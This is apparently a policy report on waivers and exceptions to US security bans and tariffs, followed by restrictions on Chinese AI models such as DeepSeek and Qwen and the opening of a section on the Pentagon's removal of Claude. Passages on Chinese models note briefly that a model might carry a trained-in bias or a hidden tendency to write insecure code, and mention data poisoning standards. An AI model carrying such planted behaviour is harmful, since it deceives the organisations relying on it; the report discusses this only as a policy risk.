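The table below puts the main bans side by side. Officials have published only part of the record, so the counts are minimums.

| Ban | Waivers or extensions | Stated ground | Renewals | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 889, Pentagon | One waiver, for about 73% of transactions | Mission need; low-risk goods | One, for two years | Lapsed on schedule in September 2022 |
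| Section 889, USAID | One waiver, for phone and internet service abroad | No compliant provider | Two | Runs to September 2028 on narrower terms |
| Huawei, existing customers | One 90-day general license | Time to switch | Five | Expired after 451 days |
| Huawei, its suppliers | 113 licenses from November 2020 to April 2021 | Case-by-case review, easier for older chips | No count | Commerce stopped most approvals around 2023 |
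| ZTE, its suppliers | One limited authorization, for July 2018 | Maintaining existing networks and equipment | None | Commerce lifted the ban after three months |
| Huawei and ZTE equipment in small carriers' networks | At least 34 extensions; two refusals | Delays outside the carrier's control | At least four carriers | 42% of projects complete by June 2026 |
| Specialty metals | Eight known national security waivers since 2009 | National security need to accept the goods | None known | F-35 contractors changed suppliers; older jets kept banned magnets |
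| Russian rocket engines | Amendments allowing more engines, finally up to 18 | No affordable substitute yet | Congress loosened the ban three times | Last US military launch in July 2024 |
| Kaspersky | None known | None | None | Held |
| TikTok, nationwide | Five orders not to enforce | Time to arrange a sale | Four | Suspended for 368 days, then a sale |
| New foreign drones and routers | 39 makers approved by September 9, 2026 | No unacceptable risk | Drone approvals lost their end date | In force |

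Officials granted almost no relief from the bans on Kaspersky and ZTE, and the two bans ended in opposite ways. The general license for Huawei had the most renewals, but it ended, and by then Commerce had made the ban stricter than the original. The number of waivers or renewals is therefore a poor guide to whether a ban works. The reasons for granting a waiver are more useful, because they suggest what would have to change before it could end.

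### Five grounds

Waivers are most often granted because applicants need more time to comply. That need should in principle end, since a rural carrier will eventually finish the work on its towers. A lack of substitutes, like the one facing aid contractors in Egypt, can last much longer because the applicant usually can't do anything about it.

Mission need can justify a waiver indefinitely, because the Pentagon always has a mission and nearly everything it buys serves that mission somehow. Its 2020 waiver ended because it had an end date, and the 2022 F-35 waiver ended because it covered a fixed batch of aircraft.

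Officials rarely cite cost as the only ground for waiving a security ban, probably because few want to write that security was too expensive. They usually include it in another ground. Under the waiver tests for clothing and specialty metals, they consider whether compliant goods are available at a fair or market price, and the Pentagon justified the early F-35 waivers partly by the cost of refitting. The Buy American Act explicitly lets an agency buy foreign goods when American ones cost too much.

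Research and testing usually justify a permanent exception, because people have to handle a suspect product to find its flaws. When the Huawei license expired in 2020, the Commerce Department kept the permission for security research. Such an exception does little harm because the quantities are small, as long as officials don't stretch the meaning of "research".

The reason given for a waiver isn't always the reason it continues. The Pentagon's 2020 waiver stayed in effect long after the year-end buying that helped justify it was over.

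### Why officials say yes

The consequences of refusing a waiver are quick and visible to everyone. If William LaPlante, the Pentagon's arms buyer, had refused the F-35 waiver in 2022, finished jets would have kept piling up, and Congress and Lockheed would have known whom to blame. Granting it meant accepting a small risk spread over many years. Any harm would probably have surfaced long after LaPlante left the job, and people might never have traced it to the waiver.

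Decisions like this can each be sensible and still add up to a bad result. It was reasonable to leave a few cheap magnets in the F-35's radar. But the metals rule exists to keep American producers in business, which depends on the total volume of orders. No single waiver determines whether a company builds a magnet plant, but many together can persuade investors not to fund one, and the next applicant can then truthfully say that no domestic source exists. MP Materials' shares fell after December's news of more magnet waivers, which suggests that investors make this calculation.

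The applicant also knows far more than the official about how difficult it would be to comply. An engine maker knows which of its suppliers could switch alloys, what the change would cost and how hard it has looked for another source. The official mostly sees what the engine maker chooses to submit, and may not have the engineers or time to check it. An applicant gains by exaggerating the problem, and the official can't easily tell when it does.

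The prospect of renewal also discourages companies from replacing banned equipment. Suppose a company gets two years to replace its equipment but expects an extension. Its cheapest course is to wait, because a later deadline might save it money. After two years it has the same equipment and the same argument for a waiver, and refusing would do as much damage as it would have done the first time. If the waiver is renewed, a competitor that met the deadline has paid for new equipment and gained nothing by it, so both companies have reason to wait next time.

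Applicants aren't always at fault for leaving a transition period unused, as the underfunded rural carriers showed. But an official reviewing a second request may struggle to tell whether a carrier couldn't finish the transition or barely started it.

Some renewals don't depend on the applicants. IANS's *US extends 178 China tariff exclusions to January 9* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the U.S. Trade Representative, who runs American trade negotiations, extended by two months all 178 exclusions from certain tariffs on Chinese goods. The exclusions, which excuse importers of particular products from the tariff, had already received several short extensions, according to Caixin (2026). The official notice gave the reason for the new extension as "ongoing discussions with China". The stated reason did not include whether importers had used the time to look for suppliers elsewhere.

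### What the steel and aluminum tariffs reveal

The best data on granting exceptions come from tariffs, because the government recorded hundreds of thousands of requests. In March 2018 President Trump imposed tariffs of 25% on many steel imports and 10% on many aluminum imports, citing national security. American companies that used the metal could ask the Commerce Department for an exclusion. Each exclusion worked as a waiver for one company and one product, usually for a year and up to a set quantity. Commerce could grant one if American producers couldn't supply enough of the product in time and at adequate quality, or for reasons of national security.

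Commerce approved most of the requests it decided for exemptions from the steel and aluminum tariffs. Refusing should have been easier than under a ban, because a company that was refused could still import the metal and pay the duty. Companies filed about 324,000 requests between March 2018 and June 2021, according to figures in GAO's *Steel and Aluminum Tariffs* (2020) and its follow-up, *Steel and Aluminum Tariffs* (2021). Commerce rejected about 42,000 of these for errors before considering them. Of the requests it had decided by the time of each audit, it approved 74% of those filed in the first 15 months and 75% of those filed afterward, counting partial approvals.

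In the first period Commerce denied 82% of the steel requests that drew an objection from an American producer and 14% of those that didn't. If nobody objected, Commerce assumed that no American producer could supply the product, so it denied requests only for technical errors, such as a wrong product code. Five companies filed about half of the objections to steel requests.

Part of the gap reflects the program's purpose, since an objection often means that a substitute exists. But Commerce also gave weight to objections that producers hadn't supported. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Decisions on Exclusions from Section 232 Tariffs Were Not Transparent* (2021) tested 115 requests that had drawn objections and found that in 47 of them, Commerce's reviewers had recommended denial even though the objector's information was missing or incomplete. For example, some objectors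 had not shown that their plants had the capacity to make the product.

Producers also had access to officials outside the formal process. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Certain Communications by Department Officials Suggest Improper Influence* (2019) found no official record of what was discussed in any of the more than 100 meetings and phone calls it examined between officials and interested companies. In one case, officials changed a test for screening requests within days of hearing from an objector, which would probably lead them to reject more requests. Lobbying can therefore make an exceptions process too strict as well as too lenient.

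Congress seems to have responded to objections in a similar way when it considered suspending tariffs on particular products between 1999 and 2006. *Protection for Free?* (Ludema, Mayda and Mishra, 2013) found that a suspension was less likely to pass when more competing American firms opposed it, even after accounting for lobbying spending.

Requests for waivers from security bans rarely face objectors. A contractor's rivals usually can't see which routers it uses, and the people whom a compromised network might harm don't know that someone has asked for a waiver. Domestic magnet producers have an interest in opposing waivers, but the Pentagon does not invite them to respond to each request. An official who hears only from the applicant will find it harder to justify a refusal.

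### Approved but never used

Commerce didn't check whether applicants needed the metal they asked for, or whether objectors could supply it. Officials told GAO that they lacked the resources to check, and that it would be inappropriate to tell a firm how much it needed. This led to many unnecessary approvals. By September 2021 Commerce had approved nearly 207,000 tariff exclusions, but importers had used only 9% of the approved steel and 11% of the approved aluminum, according to GAO's *Steel and Aluminum Tariffs* (2023).

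Some of those importers may have applied as a precaution or found another supplier. Since December 2020, Commerce had required applicants to certify that they expected to use the whole quantity, but it had not evaluated whether this helped. Other importers used exclusions in ways that Commerce had not approved, which left an estimated $32 million in duties unpaid. Some were able to exceed their approved quantities because customs officers shut off used-up exclusions by hand, often late.

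Readers should be cautious about any count of waivers, because far less metal escaped the tariffs than Commerce had approved for exemption, much as Huawei's suppliers sold less than their licenses allowed. Reviewing requests for approvals that went unused still took time from other cases. Commerce missed its own time limits on about three-quarters of the early requests and took more than a year to decide 841 of them.

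The workload also helped turn temporary exceptions into permanent ones. Commerce received 78,264 requests in 2020. That May it proposed one-year blanket approvals for product types that had never drawn an objection. The approvals it adopted in December covered 123 product codes, with no quantity limit and no end date. Officials later found that 30 of the codes were on the list by mistake and told GAO they would withdraw them. Without an end date, such errors can last until someone checks for them.

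According to GAO, Commerce stopped accepting and considering exclusion requests on February 10, 2025, when President Trump restored the tariffs in full. The exclusions had come from presidential proclamations, so the president could end them without Congress. The program had approved requests easily for seven years, and then it offered no relief. Neither policy depended much on how badly a particular company needed foreign metal.

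### Whether political connections help

Campaign money did seem to matter in the separate program for Chinese goods, which the U.S. Trade Representative ran. In *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied the 7,015 applications they could match to publicly traded companies, out of 52,747 filed between 2018 and 2020. The government approved 14.6% of the matched applications. The researchers measured each company's lobbying and campaign contributions during the 2016 election cycle, relative to its size. Companies spent that money before the tariffs existed, so they are unlikely to have spent it to win exclusions.

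The researchers then estimated how the chance of approval varied with that spending, accounting for the product, the industry, the company's finances and whether a substitute was available. Companies whose contributions to Republicans were one standard deviation higher, roughly the typical difference between companies, were 3.9 percentage points more likely to win approval. The same increase in contributions to Democrats was associated with a 3.4-point lower chance. For lobbying, the gain was about 2.2 points. They estimate that without political spending, the government would have approved about 928 applications instead of 1,022. Applications that met the official criteria were also more likely to be approved, so the rules still mattered alongside politics.

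These effects are large compared with an approval rate of 14.6%, but the study can't prove that officials traded exclusions for money. It covers only listed companies, and the lobbying result weakened when the researchers accounted for differences between states. Each exclusion also applied to every importer of the product, including a donor's competitors, so it was an imprecise way to reward the donor. The opposite effects for the two parties are the strongest evidence of favoritism. If donors were just better at explaining their problems to officials, giving to Democrats should not have lowered their chances of approval.

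When Fotak and colleagues ran the same test on 14,671 steel and aluminum requests, they found no link between political spending and approval. They credit Commerce's greater transparency and its inspector general, but that explanation is hard to accept in full given the inspector general's own reports. Commerce approved about 89% of these requests, so influence had much less room to change the outcome. Favoritism may be a greater danger where officials refuse most applicants, because an approval is then worth more. In the China program, the median company gained about $51 million in market value around the announcement.

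Nobody can run this test on the waivers under Section 889 or the Pentagon's metals rules, because the government hasn't published the refusals. The test might be useful there, since Intel received licenses to sell to Huawei but AMD did not.

### Buy American waivers

The Buy American Act of 1933 requires federal agencies to favor American goods. Agencies can buy foreign goods if American ones are unavailable or cost too much, or if buying American would go against the public interest. The act also doesn't apply to goods for use abroad. In fiscal 2017, agencies spent about $7.8 billion on foreign goods, less than 5% of their spending on products that the act might cover, according to GAO's *Buy American Act* (2018). The share ranged from about 3% to 8% over the years GAO studied.

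According to the trade blog Djaghe, the Pentagon accounted for more than 80% of that $7.8 billion, mostly for goods it used overseas or bought from allied countries under a standing public-interest exception. Most of the foreign buying therefore needed no case-by-case decision. As with the drone rules, broad exceptions written in advance reduced the need for individual waivers, so a count of waivers alone would miss most of the foreign goods.

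Even the spending figures aren't exact. GAO checked 38 contracts and found that agencies had wrongly recorded the waiver or exception in six of them. It warned that the real amount of foreign goods could be higher than reported.

In January 2021 President Biden ordered agencies to submit proposed waivers to a new office in the White House budget office and to publish them on a website. This public register was an improvement, but it initially lacked waivers based on cost, one of the main reasons to buy foreign goods. In early 2024 GAO was still urging the budget office to set a date by which agencies could report these waivers, and the budget office did not comment on that recommendation (Grier, 2024). Among the security bans in the table, only the FCC's come close to having a similar public record, with published extension decisions and lists of approved products.

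### The case for waivers

The best-known scholarly defense of waivers is *In Defense of Big Waiver*, a 2013 article by law professors David Barron and Todd Rakoff. They examined laws, such as the No Child Left Behind Act on schools, in which Congress writes detailed rules but lets an agency waive major parts of them. Members of Congress may vote for a stricter rule if they know the agency can waive it where it works badly. The rule then serves as a baseline for judging what the agency does. The agency can also adjust an outdated law when Congress is too divided to amend it.

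Past security bans suggest that early relief for those who depend on a banned product can help a ban survive. The bans on ZTE, TikTok and Russian rocket engines all began with too little relief, and pressure built until the government lifted, suspended or loosened them. The Commerce Department gave Huawei's customers a general license within days, and the ban on Huawei survived.

Waivers also correct mistakes. Congress could not have known in 2018 which countries had no compliant phone company, or which part inside a fighter jet contained a Chinese alloy. Without waivers, it would have to foresee such cases or write looser rules. A waiver under Section 889 let the Pentagon keep buying food and clothing while the ban applied to major weapons from the start. Contractors lobbied hard for a general delay, and they might have won one if the Pentagon had been unable to get a waiver.

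Temporary waivers do not always become permanent, and some also ended when they were supposed to. The intelligence director could have renewed the Pentagon's waiver in 2022 but did not. Commerce let the Huawei license expire even though some rural carriers still depended on Huawei.

Barron and Rakoff's defense of waivers is a strong argument against banning them altogether, but it depends on conditions that security waivers often don't meet. The waivers they defend often replace one way of reaching a goal with another. In 2012, for example, the Obama administration offered to excuse states from some federal welfare rules if they had other programs to increase employment among the poor, according to a review of the article in Jotwell, an online law journal. Mitt Romney's presidential campaign still accused President Obama of gutting the law. The FCC's approvals and the Section 889 waivers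 that agency heads could grant also require something in return, usually a plan, but the intelligence director can grant Section 889 waivers without requiring anything.

A statute also can't serve as a baseline if departures from it are secret. Voters and members of Congress could argue about the welfare waivers because the administration had announced them. They can't do that with undisclosed waivers, though some secrecy may be unavoidable when publishing a waiver would reveal which systems are vulnerable.

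The comparison between ZTE and Huawei also has limits. Earlier relief for ZTE's customers might not have saved the ZTE ban, because President Trump wanted a trade deal with China in 2018 and ZTE was a useful concession. A waiver program can also be too burdensome to provide the relief its defenders promise. Langevin (2021), in a policy brief for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, concluded that the Trump administration was prudent to offer relief from the metal tariffs but made the process too convoluted to prevent much of the harm.

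### Evidence that would separate a useful waiver from an eroding one

The best evidence on whether waivers are necessary would be what happened to the applicants that officials refused. If most of them found a compliant supplier within a few months, many successful applicants could probably have done the same. If they closed plants or lost customers, the waivers were probably necessary. Commerce refused tens of thousands of requests under the metal tariffs, enough for such a study, but few refusals are known under the security bans.

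Another useful measure is how much of the banned product is still in use while a waiver runs. For the Russian engines, anyone could compare the remaining launches with the legal limit. USAID urged its partners to document the lack of alternatives, but it published no figures on how many had switched. If recipients never use a waiver, officials would have to ask them whether they found a substitute or never needed one.

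Changes to a waiver's terms at renewal can help show whether it is helping the ban. Commerce narrowed the Huawei license at the first extension, which suggests it was trying to end the exception even while extending it. USAID's last renewal covered fewer contractors but ran for six more years. That length is reasonable if the market offered no alternatives, but worrying if contractors had stopped looking for them. The drone approvals, which no longer have an end date, are harder to judge because the manufacturers' plans are secret. The approvals are serving the ban's purpose if the manufacturers are moving production as promised, but otherwise they have become permanent permission to sell foreign drones.

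It also matters whether the reason for a renewal is new. A carrier that first lacked money and later lacked steel has made some progress. A contractor that twice reports having no approved supplier needs to show that it spent the time between requests testing one. President Trump's July 2026 order requires such evidence for magnet and metal waivers from January 2027, along with a dated plan, but contractors may not follow their plans. A better test of the order will be how many contractors meet their dates, and whether the Pentagon refuses to renew the waivers of those that don't.

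## Which restrictions on foreign AI models exist, and what exceptions do they carry?

The United States has no general ban on foreign AI models. Its binding federal restrictions apply to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and the only developers they name are DeepSeek and its backer, High Flyer. Civilian agencies can still use other Chinese AI. At least one government website has let people search proposed federal regulations with a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. The FBI had accused Alibaba of copying technology from the American company Anthropic.

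### The Pentagon's ban

Section 1532 of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) became law on December 18, 2025. It gave the defense secretary 30 days, until January 17, 2026, to order DeepSeek's and High Flyer's AI removed from the Pentagon's systems and devices. Contractors had to stop using it on Pentagon contracts by the same date.

The definition includes AI from any company that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, and from any company in which it directly or indirectly holds a stake of at least 20%. The text that AGORA reproduces sets no minimum for funding or support, so a small investment from High Flyer could bring an American startup's model under the ban. A contractor would have trouble finding out about such an investment.

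Other Chinese developers get much lighter treatment. Congress defined a separate class of "covered artificial intelligence company", which includes any AI company that is based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, is on the 1260H list of Chinese military companies, or is on the government's combined list of restricted foreign parties. The secretary only had to consider guidance against these companies.

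The terms "covered artificial intelligence" and "covered artificial intelligence company" are easy to confuse. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) and the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) both describe Section 1532 as a ban on AI from all four countries, as Freshfields did. Contractors who rely on these summaries may stop using Alibaba's Qwen or Moonshot's Kimi on Pentagon work until they check the text, although the section does not require them to stop or to get a waiver.

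The secretary does not seem to have widely used the power over other companies. In November 2026, AsiaOne reported that US officials had stopped short of restricting Chinese AI companies. But Congress did not require the secretary to publish guidance or explain a decision not to issue it, so a narrower order could exist without the public knowing.

### Four grounds for a waiver

The secretary may waive the ban for research, national security testing, military or intelligence operations, or "mission critical functions". The last ground is the broadest, but the research ground is also loose, because its definition sets standards for how a study is designed without limiting its subject or purpose. Congress took that definition from a 2002 law on education research. The testing ground also covers "training", which could mean either teaching analysts to recognize a Chinese model's output or using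 a Chinese model to train an American one. If it includes the latter, a waiver for a short project could leave the Pentagon with a model that depends on DeepSeek's work long after the project ended.

Congress set no time limit on these waivers and did not require notice of them. Section 1061 of the same law is stricter about waivers of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, which normally requires senior officials to review such a weapon before anyone develops or deploys it. The Pentagon must notify the defense committees in writing within 30 days of each waiver. The notice must be unclassified, though it may include a classified annex, and must give the reason for the waiver, the system concerned and how long the waiver is expected to last.

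In *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) want Congress to also require an update whenever a waiver outlasts its expected end. They note that Congress reached Section 1061 in steps, first asking for briefings on changes to the weapons policy, then annual reports. It could add similar duties to Section 1532 in a later defense bill.

The section also sets no penalty. Freshfields expects the Pentagon to make contractors certify that they comply, which would expose those who certify falsely to the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. Prosecutors enforced Section 889 through fraud law in much the same way.

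Other parts of the law could exclude some Chinese models without naming a country. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to write security standards for AI that address tampering and data poisoning, the planting of harmful material in a model's training data. Section 1533 requires a common method for assessing the Pentagon's AI models by June 2027, and an assessment of its major systems by January 2028. That assessment excludes systems with fewer than 500 Pentagon users a year and those still in research. A model that passed such tests would need no waiver, but the assessment of major systems is not due until more than two years after the law passed.

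### The intelligence agencies' ban

The intelligence agencies have their own provision, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*. It does not ban DeepSeek directly, but gives the Director of National Intelligence 60 days to write standards that require the agencies and their contractors to remove it from national security systems. These include classified and intelligence systems but not routine ones, such as payroll.

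Section 6604 covers "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service", while Section 1532 covers any AI that DeepSeek developed. An intelligence agency that downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran them on its own servers could argue it was using neither the application nor a service. Section 6604 also does not cover High Flyer's other AI.

The director must include exceptions for "national security purposes and research activities" and standards for reducing the risks. Nearly everything an intelligence agency does has a national security purpose, so the ban will have little effect unless the standards define the exception more narrowly than the law does. Unlike the Pentagon's waivers, these exceptions can be standing categories, so an analyst whose work fits one might not have to ask for permission. Congress did not require the director to report how often agencies use them.

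### Attempts to extend the ban

In June 2025 Representatives John Moolenaar, a Republican, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, introduced the No Adversarial AI Act. It would bar all federal agencies from buying or using AI from companies tied to China and other foreign adversaries. SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies* reported exceptions for research and counterterrorism.

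Accounts differ on how hard those exceptions would be to get. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported that agencies would need approval from Congress and the White House budget office. EcomCrew's *Bipartisan Bill Would Permanently Bar Chinese AI From U.S. Federal Agencies* said agencies would have to justify an exception in writing and notify Congress. Few agencies would seek Congress's approval to test a chatbot, so the first version would come close to a ban without waivers. The second would allow waivers but, unlike the Pentagon's clause, leave a record of them.

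Krishnamoorthi also tried to attach a ban to the fiscal 2026 defense bill. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–8* would have given a federal supply-chain council 60 days to list all AI produced or developed by a foreign adversary, and the budget office 180 days to publish the list. The final law restricted only the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. A published list would have settled whether Qwen or Kimi was banned, which Section 1532 leaves to the secretary. The No Adversarial AI Act would also let a developer get its model off the list by showing that no foreign adversary controls or influences it, according to EcomCrew.

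In March 2026 the General Services Administration tried contract terms instead, proposing a clause for its government-wide purchasing contracts that would require contractors to use only American AI systems on federal work. The clause would exclude French models as well as Chinese ones. It would be simpler to state than a list of adversaries but would probably bring many more requests for exceptions, as the FCC found when it banned all foreign-made routers.

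The defense bill for fiscal 2027 offers Congress another chance. The House passed its version on July 22, 2026, by 219 votes to 206, MeriTalk reported. Eight days earlier, the Senate had failed to get the votes to begin debate because Democrats objected to the bill's cost and to the president's military actions involving Iran. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the House bill with a Senate committee's version in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, published on November 17, former Republican congressman Tiahrt (2026) urged Congress to finish the bill without provisions that might harm the AI chip industry.

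AI was among the main China issues in both versions of the 2027 US defence bill, according to The Star's *China competition looms large in 2027 US defence bill* (2026). House members also voted to restrict other technologies, according to *H.R. 8800*, the House Republican Cloakroom's guide to floor amendments. They voted to bar the Pentagon from buying certain chips made in China and from using blockchain networks that originate in countries of concern, and to phase out its contracts with retailers that use payment equipment tied to foreign adversaries.

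Another amendment the House adopted does not mention AI models but could affect them. Contractors that the Pentagon considers critical to its operations would have 72 hours to report any hardware, software or firmware on certain networks that was made by, or is linked to, a Chinese entity. If "software" includes a model's weights, a contractor running Qwen on one of those networks would have to report it, which would give the Pentagon information about its suppliers' AI that it never had about their routers.

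### Lists and sanctions

Officials can also blacklist a Chinese AI developer, but the existing blacklists do little to stop Americans from using its models. The Commerce Department added Zhipu, a Beijing developer, to the Entity List in January 2025. Americans could still download Zhipu's models because the list restricts only exports, as it did with Huawei.

Section 805 gives the 1260H list more effect on buyers by limiting what the Pentagon may buy from listed companies. In December 2025, nine Republican lawmakers asked the Pentagon to add DeepSeek to the list, according to NTD's *Pentagon Pressed to Add to China Blacklist*. Section 1532 already keeps DeepSeek out of the Pentagon's systems, but a listing would add Section 805's stricter waiver terms, including a phase-out plan.

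Alibaba, which makes Qwen, is on the 1260H list. If a free model counts as a listed company's product, contractors could lose the right to use Qwen in what they sell the Pentagon when the second part of Section 805 takes effect in June 2027. This could happen even if the secretary never issues guidance under Section 1532. Contractors cannot yet be sure that a free model counts, because Congress wrote Section 805 mainly with physical supply chains in mind. They also cannot be sure that Alibaba will stay on the list, because it is suing over its listing.

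Sanctions would be harsher. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused China of stealing American AI companies' intellectual property on an "industrial scale" through distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one to gain similar abilities at lower cost. The State Department then began raising the issue with other governments. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration could sanction Chinese AI companies found to have stolen technology this way.

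Sanctions might carry an exemption that the administration did not choose. Most sanctions rest on a law that gives the president emergency economic powers, and that law exempts "informational materials". In 2020 judges relied partly on that exemption to block the Commerce Department's restrictions on TikTok. A company that distributes a Chinese model could argue that published weights are informational materials too. The argument would be weaker for a paid service that runs on a Chinese company's servers.

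### A plan to disclose rather than ban

In November 2026, Reuters reported that the Treasury Department and the White House science office had discussed making American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI models. It was unclear from the story, carried by AsiaOne, whether the idea was gaining support or would lead to a formal rule. Officials hoped to discourage the use of Chinese AI without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. The idea also fits the administration's general opposition to regulating AI.

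A disclosure rule would need few waivers because it would not stop anyone from using a model. It would also produce public information that the security bans rarely provide. Nobody can count the companies that kept Huawei equipment under a Section 889 waiver, for example. Under a disclosure rule, anyone could count the companies that reported using Qwen, so Congress would know how many businesses a later ban would disrupt.

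The effect on companies is harder to predict. Some would drop a Chinese model to avoid embarrassment, as officials intend. But if many respected companies disclosed using one, others might conclude it was acceptable. Companies would also have to know what their suppliers use, and a supplier may not say that it built its product on a Chinese model, as Cursor's customers found with Composer 2.

Moolenaar welcomed the plan, calling disclosure "an important step". He and Representative Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, have been investigating American companies that use Chinese AI. They sent letters to Airbnb, to Cursor's maker Anysphere, and to DoorDash, whose co-founder said the company sends some tasks in an internal system to Kimi.

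### The argument over a ban

American companies use Chinese open-weight models mainly because they cost less than the leading American models and perform well enough. In October 2026, the three most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among many companies' models, were all Chinese. That ranking probably overstates their market share, since many large customers buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, but it shows that many developers would have to switch under a broad ban.

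Companies also say they have already dealt with the main security risk. Airbnb, which uses Qwen in its customer service agent, said its AI "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that it runs its few Chinese models only through American providers, which keeps data separate. Thomson Reuters said it had substantially retrained Qwen and runs it entirely on its own systems. These arrangements address the concern about sending data to China, which was a large part of the case against TikTok.

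Moolenaar argues that risks remain even when an American company runs a Chinese model on its own equipment. The model keeps whatever its developer trained into it, which could include a bias toward Beijing's views or a tendency to write insecure code in certain situations. Retraining might remove some of these traits, but a company may not know what to look for.

Those who want a tougher policy also fear that Beijing is using cheap models to make American companies dependent on Chinese AI. The comparison with Huawei is imperfect. A phone company depends on Huawei for parts and updates, but a company that has downloaded Qwen can keep running it even if Alibaba disappears. Dependence could still grow, because a company that designs its products around Qwen will want the next version, and Alibaba could stop publishing the weights or charge for them. Competition from free Chinese models might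 also make it harder for American developers to earn a return on open models, which could eventually leave fewer substitutes.

The complaint about distillation is a better argument for sanctions than for a ban on use. If a Chinese company stole American technology, a sanction would punish that company. Forbidding Airbnb to run a free copy of Alibaba's model on an American server would cost Alibaba little money, although it would deny Alibaba the influence that comes from wide use.

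The Chinese Embassy said that politicizing technology would "only stifle global AI advances" and that Beijing would defend its companies' interests. Possible retaliation is a reason for caution, as it was for Germany over Huawei, but less so for a ban on the government's own use, which explains why Congress has found it easier to restrict the Pentagon than Airbnb. Supporters of a wider ban can also point to American alternatives, including open-weight models from Meta, Nvidia and Reflection AI.

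### States and other governments

Several American states and foreign governments restricted DeepSeek within weeks of its chatbot becoming popular in January 2025. Most of them limited what public employees could use and did not restrict private companies.

| Government | What it restricted in early 2025 | Main exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | DeepSeek and several other Chinese-linked apps on state devices | An agency head may approve a specific need, such as an investigation |
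| New York | DeepSeek's app on devices and networks that the state technology office manages | Devices and networks that the office does not manage |
| Australia | DeepSeek's products, apps and web services on federal government systems | Government-owned corporations such as Australia Post and the national broadcaster |
| Taiwan | DeepSeek in government agencies, public schools, state-owned companies and critical infrastructure | Other private companies and individuals |
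| South Korea | New downloads of the app, for about ten weeks | People who already had the app, and users of the website |

Texas has stricter rules for exceptions than the Pentagon does, although far less is at stake. Under the state's model security plan for banned technologies, an agency's head must personally approve each exception and report it to the state's technology department. Exceptions for employees' own devices must last for a set period. The plan also advises agencies to keep the banned technology, where practicable, on devices and networks not used for other state business.

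The device bans in Texas and New York inconvenience employees as little as the federal TikTok device ban did, because employees can use a different chatbot. But such bans mostly target apps that send data to China, and do less to restrict Chinese models built into other companies' products, which employees might use without knowing it.

Taiwan's restrictions on DeepSeek cover more kinds of organizations than Australia's. Australia left out government-owned corporations, which usually run their own technology, so they can use DeepSeek without a government exemption. Taiwan included state-owned companies, schools, and critical infrastructure, including some run by private companies. Its restrictions therefore cover more of the organizations that China might want to spy on or disrupt, but they also apply to users with more varied needs, such as university researchers who want to study the model.

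South Korea's privacy regulator suspended new downloads of DeepSeek in February 2025 over privacy faults that the company could correct. Several ministries separately blocked the service on their work computers over security concerns. The regulator later found that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without their consent. Downloads resumed in late April without a waiver, because DeepSeek had revised its privacy terms and met the regulator's demands. American officials could not easily set similar conditions for their own ban, because DeepSeek cannot exempt itself from Chinese law.

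### China's limits on foreign AI and chips

China restricts foreign AI mainly by controlling what companies may offer to the public. Rules in force since August 2023 require developers of public chatbots to follow the government's content rules, and services that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have other agencies block it.

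China's generative AI rules exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China. A Chinese manufacturer could therefore run an American open-weight model in its own offices without an assessment under these rules. The exemption lets Chinese developers learn from foreign models while the government keeps control of what the public sees. The Pentagon's ban has no comparable exemption for research, so its researchers must ask the secretary for a waiver.

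Projects well under way could be exempted from China's restrictions on foreign AI chips. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told data centers with state funding to use only Chinese chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide case by case on those further along. The cutoff spared officials from reviewing every project and limited exceptions to those that would cost the most to change. It also favored projects that had installed foreign chips quickly, which might encourage others to do the same before any future restrictions.

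## What did the Pentagon's removal of Claude show about taking an AI model out of service?

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, is an American company, and its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon was over contract terms, not foreign control. But the removal of Claude is a rare full test of ordering a large organization to stop using a widely used AI model. The Pentagon gave itself six months to finish and took a little over seven.

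Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. It considered AI too unreliable for such weapons and believed that existing law did not anticipate AI surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes because it held that the military should decide how to use its own tools. According to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* (2026), it also held that it could not argue over individual cases with a private company.

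### The order and the exemption memo

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and until early 2026 it was the only AI model authorized in classified settings, according to Fortune (2026). They used it mostly to sift and summarize intelligence reports, including during the war with Iran. Many users reached it through the Maven Smart System, a military data platform run by the American company Palantir.

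On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to do so. About an hour later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with the company. Within days, Hegseth made the designation formal under two laws. Fortune reported that former officials, including former CIA director Michael Hayden, objected that Congress had meant this power for companies "beholden to Beijing or Moscow."

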